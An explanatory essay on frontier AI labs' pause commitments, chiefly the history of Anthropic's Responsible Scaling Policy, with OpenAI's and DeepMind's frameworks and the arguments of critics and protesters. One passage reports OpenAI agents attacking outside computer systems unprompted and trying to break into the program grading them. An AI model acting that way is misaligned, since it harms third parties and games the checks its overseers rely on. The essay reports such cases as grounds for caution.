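# Does refusing to promise a unilateral pause discredit a safety-focused AI lab?

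## What does a lab refuse when it will not promise to pause?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best-known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Where the frontier begins is a matter of convention. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis would define it by scores on a set of benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), which would exclude startups and university groups.

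Many people at frontier AI labs believe that the systems they are building could cause a catastrophe, and some founded a lab for that reason. Anthropic is the clearest case. It is a safety-focused lab, meaning a frontier lab that gives reducing the dangers of AI as a reason for its existence. When such a lab declines to promise that it will stop if its models become too dangerous, the refusal looks worse than it would from an ordinary software firm. Whether it is worse depends on which promise the lab declined, and people who argue about this often have different promises in mind.

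### Why people who fear AI build it

The case for building starts from the belief that powerful AI will arrive whether or not any careful company takes part. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) based this belief on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with their size and the amount of data they are trained on. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so there was plenty of room for further growth. The company acknowledged that the whole picture might be wrong, but thought it too plausible to dismiss.

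Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that if AI is coming anyway, it matters a great deal who builds it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the odds of disaster depend on which safeguards developers install, how carefully they train a model, how well they can inspect it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

Anthropic argued in 2023 that small models, which a researcher could study at a university, are the wrong ones for safety research. It said that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written list of principles. Anthropic added that researchers need to see how a method's behaviour changes as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous,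 only someone who has one will be able to produce convincing evidence. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic, likewise treats a shortage of computing power and a botched training run as threats to the company's safety work, because that work depends on access to frontier technology.

The last part of the case is the effect on other companies, which Amodei calls the Race to the Top. A lab shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good press then pushes its rivals to match it. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few of these messages, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his own recollection, and he has an interest in the claim. The claim is also easier to believe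 of a testing procedure or a published risk report than of a pause, because a rival would lose much more by copying a pause.

Amodei concedes that the strategy has conflicting effects, since a lab at the front has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads this as an admission that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) so that it can also race to the top, and that this draws its rivals into both races.

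A pause by one company fits badly with this reasoning, because a lab that stopped alone would lose its access to the newest models and much of its influence while others kept developing AI. Yet stopping was part of the mission from early on. In the 2023 statement, Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. Its own job would then be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm. In a slightly milder scenario, the world might put its effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime. The company also said it planned to make commitments, in a form outsiders could read, to develop models past a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards.

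### Four promises

"Will you promise to pause?" can ask for at least four things.

| Promise | Must a danger appear first? | Must rivals act too? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | No | No |
| Stop when a stated danger appears (a unilateral pause commitment) | Yes | No |
| Stop if named rivals also stop (a reciprocal pledge) | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Stop under a verified agreement (a coordinated pause) | Depends on the terms | Yes, and someone checks |

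Labs find it easiest to refuse the demand to stop now. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense when people began proposing one in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one might misbehave. He now supports slowing down, but not a general halt. He wants what he calls "pacing", in which companies keep training but take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders confirm this.

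Anthropic used to promise that if a model reached a certain threshold of capability, it would stop training the model unless it could be sure of its safety. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how the company will handle catastrophic risks. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and it makes no exception for what competitors might be doing. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported.

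Hassabis came close to promising a reciprocal pause at Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he replied. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (New Savanna, 2026) reprints the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter. Advocating a pause is a much weaker commitment than promising one. A reciprocal pledge would have to name the rivals, define what counts as stopping, and give each company some reason to believe that the others had stopped.

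A verified agreement is meant to supply that reason. Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who would have nearly the access of an employee and could report whether a lab keeps its commitments. He compares them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Without such checks, a company that had stopped would have to take its rivals' word that they had stopped too. Competitors who agree among themselves to hold back a product also risk breaking antitrust law. When Amodei published his plan, it was unclear whether antitrust enforcers would allow it, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, and Amodei says that some forms of coordination will need government support.

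The word "unconditional" causes a lot of confusion because it can refer to either column of the table. It can describe a promise with no trigger, under which the lab stops whether or not there is danger. It can also describe a promise to stop when the danger appears, even if rivals carry on. A company that says it cannot make an unconditional promise sounds reasonable if the listener has the first meaning in mind. Under the second meaning, it is refusing something that Anthropic, by its own description, had committed itself to for more than two years.

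The dispute is mostly about rivals. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the February 2026 change by telling Time magazine, in a remark quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Critics of the change object to this reasoning. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company gave up a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. That promise was conditional, and nobody in this exchange was asking Anthropic to stop regardless of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, now has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

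A lab can also combine both conditions in one promise, by agreeing to stop when a danger appears unless a rival continues without equivalent safeguards. This exception is called an escape clause. Such a promise has a trigger and reads like a unilateral commitment, but in a close race some rival is nearly always continuing, so it may bind the lab no more than a reciprocal pledge would.

A commitment to pause can also be weak because of its trigger. In his November essay, Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't make this conditional on what rivals do, so it resembles the old commitment. But the trigger is a change in the company's own beliefs, which nobody outside can measure. The blogger thezvi makes a related complaint, that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks he would notice that building AI safely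 had become impossible and would then act on it.

### Training, internal use and release

A pause could mean that a lab stops training a model, stops using it inside the company, or stops releasing it to customers, and these protect against different risks.

Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training a large model, in which it learns general patterns from an enormous amount of data. Halting pretraining delays the next generation of models, but the lab can go on refining and selling the ones it already has.

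Holding back a release keeps a model away from people who would misuse it. Anthropic did this with the first version of its model Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and kept for safety research. It began to deploy the model once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Elon Musk, who runs the rival lab xAI, said in September 2026 that research itself is unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to deploy what they develop, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

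Some dangers arise before a model is released, however. Two events led Amodei to call for pacing. In one, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The other was the growth of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which he says has begun across the industry. Because recursive self-improvement depends on internal use, a lab that withholds a model from the public but uses it to build its successor has given up some revenue and may not have slowed down at all.

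In late 2026 Anthropic restricted training, release and internal deployment, each to a limited extent. It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. It postponed the launch of some models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and it delayed the full internal deployment of an advanced model to test and monitor it further. It also plans to test a 14-day wait before using new advanced models to improve later ones. Research and development continued at a smaller scale.

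The delay came about nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. A lab that refuses to promise a pause may therefore still pause when it sees reason to, just as it could rewrite a promise before having to act on it. Without the promise, outsiders lose a standard, fixed in advance, to which they could hold the company. Amodei has said the delay may grow longer if the safety work has not produced results by January, but Anthropic will judge those results itself.

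### Where the labs stand

Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to pause unilaterally. It has instead committed to admitting embedded evaluators whatever others do, and it is asking for limits that would bind the whole industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that his company will also take on embedded evaluators, but this does not commit it to pausing. Google DeepMind's Hassabis has suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators, and in July 2026 he proposed an American standards body through which the labs could coordinate a slowdown if tests uncovered major risks, as reported in Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*.

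None of the three labs now promises to stop at a stated danger whatever its rivals do, and all three have shown some interest in shared restraint. Critics argue that this refusal discredits a lab that says it exists to make AI safe, because a company that won't commit to stopping is racing like any other, whatever its stated reasons. The labs reply that stopping alone would just let the least careful developers set the pace, so the only pause worth promising is one their rivals join.

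## What did the labs promise, and what did they change?

In a footnote to the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that it would not judge its models by comparison with other companies' models, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". If a rival's model posed a catastrophic risk, that did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to pose one too. By February 2026 the company had rewritten the policy around the argument it had once rejected, that what matters is the total danger from everyone's models. It made this change in stages, and the most important early step was also in a footnote.

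### The promise of 2023

Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels the US government uses for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic placed its own models at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each level required some safeguards before Anthropic trained or stored a model at that level, and others before anyone used it.

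Under this scheme, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safeguards. Scaling meant any broad increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms.

The procedure was fairly specific. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method) grew fourfold, and every three months. It designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold margin before the real danger. If a test was triggered and the next level's security was not ready, the company would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it could write a better test but had to amend the policy before resuming training. Otherwise, training would remain paused until the security was in place.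 If a model had already overshot the threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to it, and executives would decide whether to delete it.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Version 2.2, from May 2025, no longer included that promise. Instead, the company promised to run exercises for a pause and to warn staff that one might happen.

Outsiders had good reason to treat these commitments as firm. Anthropic called its level 3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints" and expected them to matter within a year or two. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company described its commitment to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own policy.

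However, Anthropic could change the policy with the approval of its board of directors. The board first had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company, but the trust had no veto. Anthropic expected most amendments to be small, and it described only one situation in which it could imagine loosening the rules substantially. This was an "extreme emergency" in which AI would help in the defence, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case in public as far as it could.

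So the 2023 promise bound Anthropic only as long as its board wanted it to. But readers had little warning that the board might drop the central commitment when there was no emergency.

### A wider exception

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in October 2024, kept a rule that the company would pause training if a model in pretraining matched one that needed level 3 security and that security was not ready. Footnote 18 added an escape clause. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger.

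This argument relies on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. The company refused to use this reasoning when it defined its safety levels in 2023.

The new exception was much wider than the old one. In 2023 the example was a "clearly bad actor" on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. In 2024 any frontier developer could trigger the exception, including an ordinary commercial competitor, even if it had not yet crossed the threshold. Anthropic also no longer had to consult a government first. It promised instead to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and to put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The list of most notable changes at the end of the document doesn't include this one.

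Version 2.0 also changed how a pause would begin. Under version 1.0, a test specified in advance could stop training. Under version 2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the company had made a good enough case that a model was safely below the threshold. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that fixed tests go out of date quickly and can miss new dangers. The new rule was stricter in one way, because the company had to treat a model as dangerous if it could not make that case. But an outsider can check a fixed test much more easily than an executive's judgement.

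A full stop also became a last resort. If the proper safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of a model's answers. It would withdraw or delete the model only if these failed, and it expected that to be rare.

Some of the loosening came from a year of trying to follow the rules. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short of version 1.0. It finished one round of tests three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then doubled the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin. It also decided that early signs of self-copying would prompt more testing instead of level 3 safeguards.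 But it added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Anthropic also made a smaller promise in 2023, to define the warning signs for each level before it trained models at the level below, so that it would never reach a danger it had not planned for. It dropped this promise in version 2.1 of its policy, in March 2025, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels.

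Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the pause rule and the escape clause unchanged but narrowed the range of insiders the company had to guard against. It still did not fully describe the level 4 safeguards, which Anthropic expected to need for a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Anthropic said it would add the details later.

### The February 2026 rewrite

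On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was one of the policy's thresholds. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required level 3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing the wrong goals, but would not in itself have forced a pause. Higher thresholds required security against state-backed thieves.

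Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which a lab that pauses alone lets its least careful rivals set the pace. Kaplan made the same point more bluntly to Time. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the promise before any rival had made it hard to keep.

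The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. For some dangers, though, its own commitments nearly match those recommendations. For example, it expects to keep meeting them for models that could help someone with a basic science education make a known type of chemical or biological weapon.

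For more advanced weapons, Anthropic promises less than it recommends for the industry. It recommends that every developer protect models that could help with such weapons so well that even a well-funded group would be unlikely to steal them or get round their safeguards. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as level 3, applied to more uses, and policy advice to governments. Under version 2.2, it had expected a similar threshold to require level 4. The two thresholds are defined differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but the company's unilateral promise had become weaker for one of the dangers that worried it most.

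The gap is widest for models that could take over AI research. For these, Anthropic lists projects it will carry out, including ambitious security research and monitoring all its critical development work, but says it cannot on its own guarantee that such advanced AI is safe.

Many of the detailed goals are now in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes them as public goals that it will grade itself against, not hard commitments. One was to build an internal system that could find ways round its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records this goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. The company compared the system with the results of reward programmes it had run between April and September. So the goals do lead to work, although Anthropic chose this one, set its deadline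 and judged the result.

The rewrite also added some checks. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and say when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from rivals' models. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Previously, the escape clause was a footnote with no approval procedure of its own.

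| Version | What would stop work | Who decides | How rivals affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A warning test goes off and safeguards are not ready | The test, followed by the company's analysis | Only an extreme emergency loosens the rules |
| 2.0 (October 2024) and 2.2 (May 2025) | The company cannot show that a model is below a threshold, and safeguards are not ready | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A reckless rival, or one about to be, may justify weaker safeguards |
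| 3.0 (February 2026) and 3.4 (July 2026) | A very advanced model without a strong safety argument, in two situations that depend on rivals | The same two people, plus the board and trust if marginal risk is important | Evidence about rivals decides whether the promise applies at all |

Anthropic's rule for amending its policy hardly changed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Under versions 2.0 and 2.2, Anthropic had to update the public text before a change took effect, but since version 3.0 it may publish the change on the day it takes effect.

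### When would Anthropic still delay?

Two promises to delay remain, both in an appendix on competitors, and both apply only to "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defined these narrowly, as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. A model that could help design a new biological weapon but couldn't speed up AI research this much would not trigger either promise.

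The first promise applies when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, whether or not the model is any safer.

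The second covers a race in which everyone is careful. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all the competitors that have such models, or are close to having them, can make a strong case for their safety, it will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay until it does. This condition is hard to meet, since one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. In a third situation, where a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but does not promise to delay.

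This leaves out the case that most worries people who want a pause. Suppose Anthropic and one careless rival are both close to automating AI research. Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and its competitors aren't all careful, so neither promise applies. Anthropic would still have to publish a Risk Report and keep its level 3 protections.

The appendix also reverses the burden of proof. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to identify a reckless rival before it could relax its safeguards. Now it has to wait only if it is confident that there is no such rival. Labs keep their most advanced work secret, so Anthropic will rarely have evidence this strong, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

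The appendix isn't a reciprocal pledge in the ordinary sense either, because it names no rivals and depends on their safety rather than on whether they have stopped. It could still have a similar effect if every serious competitor halted well short of such a model and Anthropic had clear evidence of this. The first promise would then require Anthropic to hold back until it could show that its own model was safe.

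After readers of version 3.0 asked for clarification, Anthropic added in April 2026 that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. In the July text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. That promise is very hard to break, because it only commits the company to consider pausing. Anthropic regards the change as a clarification, which seems right, since no earlier version had forbidden it to pause.

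The July revision matters more for what would trigger the promises. A model now counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Anthropic decided that a model would not count if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down, keeping overall progress constant. It wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress doesn't point to that. So AI could be doing a very large share of the work at Anthropic before either promise to delay applied.

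Other revisions in 2026 concerned oversight. Since April the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Since July Anthropic has had to show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees. It had previously promised them to all staff with regular clearance, but changed this, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

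Anthropic did slow down in November 2026, but apparently not because this policy required it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the six-week delay proactive and said no safety or security risk had prompted it. The company may still make a new kind of promise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that it is preparing a policy framework on the speed of AI research, because rules against deploying dangerous models may not be enough. The plan comes from the October roadmap, so it is a goal rather than a commitment.

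### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made an earlier promise that went further in one respect. In its 2018 Charter, it said it would stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project was close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of "close".

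The other project also had to share OpenAI's values and care about safety. The Charter therefore commits OpenAI to give way only to a careful rival, but labs now cite careless rivals when they decline to pause. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and never said who would judge whether a rival qualified. An outsider would probably struggle to show that the condition had been met.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it would halt further development of a model at its highest risk level, "Critical", until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it also said it might lower its own requirements if another developer built or released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

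OpenAI's conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote. OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that the rival has actually done this, not just that it is on its way. It also has to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's footnote did not include that last requirement, so in principle it would have let the company drop to the rival's level of protection.

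Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It argued that some safeguards do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them, and it presented those safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry. Whether Google DeepMind adopts its own protocols may depend on whether others do, even if no competitor is acting recklessly.

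Anthropic had wanted other developers to adopt policies like its own. Within six months of its October 2024 footnote, both of its main rivals published similar exceptions, though this doesn't show that they got the idea from Anthropic. Google DeepMind also separated what the industry should do from what one company would promise, a year before Anthropic rewrote its policy along those lines.

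## Why do critics say that refusing means racing?

Each of the three leading labs now has a safety policy under which a rival's conduct can excuse it from a safeguard. Critics take these exceptions as a sign that the labs will never stop. Their argument has four steps:

1. The lab says that the technology it is building could cause a catastrophe.
2. A lab that believed this would stop at some point.
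3. This lab will not bind itself to any such point.
4. So it will behave like any other competitor.

The critics disagree about how much of this they need, and about what follows from it.

### Does the lab believe in the danger?

Amodei and Hassabis both signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Denys Sheremet, who joined a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in September 2025, argued that someone who says such things should act accordingly (Waite, 2025, *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*).

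Amodei doesn't withdraw the warning, but he argues that the right choices in how developers build AI can make the risks very small. On this view, a lab can say that AI might kill everyone and also that its current model won't. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of its models going off the rails from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 risk report, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

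This is a good answer to people who want the lab to stop today, but not to people who want a promise to pause later, since that promise would require nothing of the lab until the rating rose much further. Some people close to the work also doubt that the risk can be made small so easily. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 because he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

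### Would a believer stop?

Amodei accepts the second step, since he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The disagreement is about whether rivals should affect the decision. In a June 2026 passage that Lawfare quoted, Anthropic argued that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the world lacks.

In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that "someone else will do it" is not one. He allows that a cost-benefit analysis could sometimes favour going ahead.

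Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, coined the term SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", for the view that a careful company must stop even if it expects others to keep racing. He thinks stopping would ruin the fallback plan, in which careful companies reach powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safe.

Many critics ask for something more modest. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a lab that stops its capability research on its own terms, moves the staff to safety work and products, and invites others to join. If nobody does, it starts training again. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also thinks a company may find this easier than a reciprocal pledge, which would require it to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing. Lifland similarly wants a pause in AI research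 as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. Development would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the competition allowed.

So the second step requires a lab to find out whether stopping would lead others to stop too, not to stay stopped while they overtake it. The labs' warning about careless rivals catching up is much weaker against a pause of a few months that the lab can end.

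### Does refusing to promise mean having no limit?

The third step describes the current policies correctly, but a lab may have a limit that it won't bind itself to. Holden Karnofsky, who argued inside Anthropic for the February 2026 rewrite, says he has written down the circumstances in which he would favour a unilateral pause. He objects to making such conditions binding because he thinks companies know too little to choose their commitments well. Zvi, who reports this, thinks it means Anthropic will release its models in nearly all circumstances.

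Critics distrust unwritten limits because they have already seen written ones abandoned. Ruby Bloom, one of the people Zvi quotes, recalls that in 2022 Anthropic employees told him to worry less because the company had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. When that commitment lapsed, they pointed to the RSP. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, once rebuked someone for doubting the policy, saying that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He also thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether it would, and by April 2026 the market's probability was about zero.

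Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to warn that AI could cause extinction, said after the rewrite that he had been right to call the policy empty. One reader looked for a written prediction from before then and found none, but another remembered Yudkowsky making such predictions to Anthropic staff in 2024.

Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop, and that its new commitments still had "some heft" because they let outsiders check more. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to drop the old policy, which he considers unworkable, but he blames the company for publishing it and letting people rely on it.

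This history damages the company's credibility, but it also weakens the critics' argument. If Anthropic's promises are as unreliable as Yudkowsky says, a new promise to pause would reassure nobody, and it is hard to see why refusing to make one is so damning. The critics' complaint about broken assurances is stronger than their complaint about the missing promise. What a promise to pause could prove about a company is a question for signalling theory.

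### Will it behave like any other competitor?

The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three, because a lab can stop without having promised to. Anthropic's six-week training delay, which Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, was a small example. Zvi had allowed for this in April, when he said he had more hope of a lab taking a stand now than of one promising to take a stand later. He also pledged to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a significant sacrifice to pause for an extended period.

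A six-week delay to pretraining would probably do little to slow dangerous capabilities. In the AI Futures Project's model, it puts them off by a median of only two or three days if research continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. In the same model, Anthropic's planned 14-day wait before using new models for AI research would have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of that research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout.

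We also can't learn much from a pause unless we know what an ordinary competitor would have done. OpenAI stopped training its most capable model for a little over two weeks before releasing it in September. To set itself apart, Anthropic would have to give up more than OpenAI does when facing a similar danger.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubts that the difference in motive matters. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) compares the plan of the open racers, who want America to win, with the plan in which careful companies build powerful AI early and then spend their lead on safety. He says the two are very different in tone but functionally "basically the exact same thing". Under both plans, the good company accelerates now. The plans differ only later, when the careful lab has a lead and must decide whether to spend it on safety, so nobody can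 tell them apart by watching the early race.

Amodei says the Race to the Top is about setting an example, not about building safe AI before a rival builds the unsafe kind. Those aims differ in theory, but in practice his strategy still gives Anthropic a reason to be in front, and the company has built some of the most capable models in the world.

### What the hunger strikers asked for

The September 2025 hunger strikes became the best-known protests against the labs' position, and people often confuse their demands. Guido Reichstadter began his on 1 September outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He called on the company's managers, directors and employees to "immediately stop their reckless actions" and to repair the harm already done. The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) lists three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it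 use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that Amodei explain what gives him the right to risk other people's lives. Reichstadter left a letter with a security guard asking Amodei for a meeting. Two weeks later the company had not responded publicly.

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, started his strike outside Google DeepMind in London on 5 September. His open letter asked Hassabis to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if every other big developer, Chinese as well as Western, stopped too. He told Waite he had looked for a demand that would improve the world and that Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks. In an essay for Business Insider (2025), he asked for a slightly different commitment, not to release another frontier model if the other leading companies agreed to the same, and said this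 "isn't about one lab unilaterally halting progress".

The SF Standard reported that both men wanted a halt conditional on other companies halting too. That is true of Trazzi, who was asking for a reciprocal pledge, which a company could make even if it believed everything the labs say about unilateral pauses. But Reichstadter's own words contain no such condition. He was asking Anthropic to halt even if others didn't, which it now says it can't do.

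Later protesters followed Trazzi. In March 2026 the campaign StopTheRace.ai asked the labs to commit to a mutual pause. It left Google DeepMind off its route because Hassabis had informally accepted the idea. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* called the request reasonable but very unlikely to succeed, and noted that Anthropic had expressed interest but had not explicitly committed.

### Insincere, outcompeted or self-defeating

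Critics who say Anthropic will behave much like its rivals could mean that its leaders never intended to stop, that they do intend to but competition will prevent them, or that the company does harm even if its leaders keep their word.

Serious critics rarely accuse Anthropic outright of insincerity. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, says it is unclear whether Anthropic "institutionally" cares about what it tells its safety-minded supporters, which is a criticism of the organisation more than of anyone's private beliefs. Zvi thinks Anthropic benefited so much from the impression that the RSP was binding that outsiders shouldn't assume the impression was an accident, but he also says the rewrite doesn't mean the company doesn't care about safety. An insincere company would drop a promise under pressure, but so would a sincere one that had misjudged its situation.

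A very different group of critics is much readier to allege insincerity, saying that the talk of danger and pausing is itself marketing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes reactions to Amodei's September essay as ranging from "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" (a company's first sale of shares to the public) to the view that pacing is nowhere near enough. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asks whether the proposal is a safety pause or a strategic retreat, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both competing for market dominance before listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun described a belief on the left that the companies had invented AI risk as a marketing tactic, though she thought this belief had faded by September 2026.

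The venture capitalist David Sacks made a similar attack from the right. According to The Executive Brief, which relays a Business Insider report, he mocked an unnamed lab for warning that AI could end humanity and then choosing to "race ahead anyway". Reichstadter makes much the same criticism and concludes that the lab should stop. People who think the warnings are marketing conclude that there is little reason to stop, because they dispute the first step of the argument, which the hunger strikers accept.

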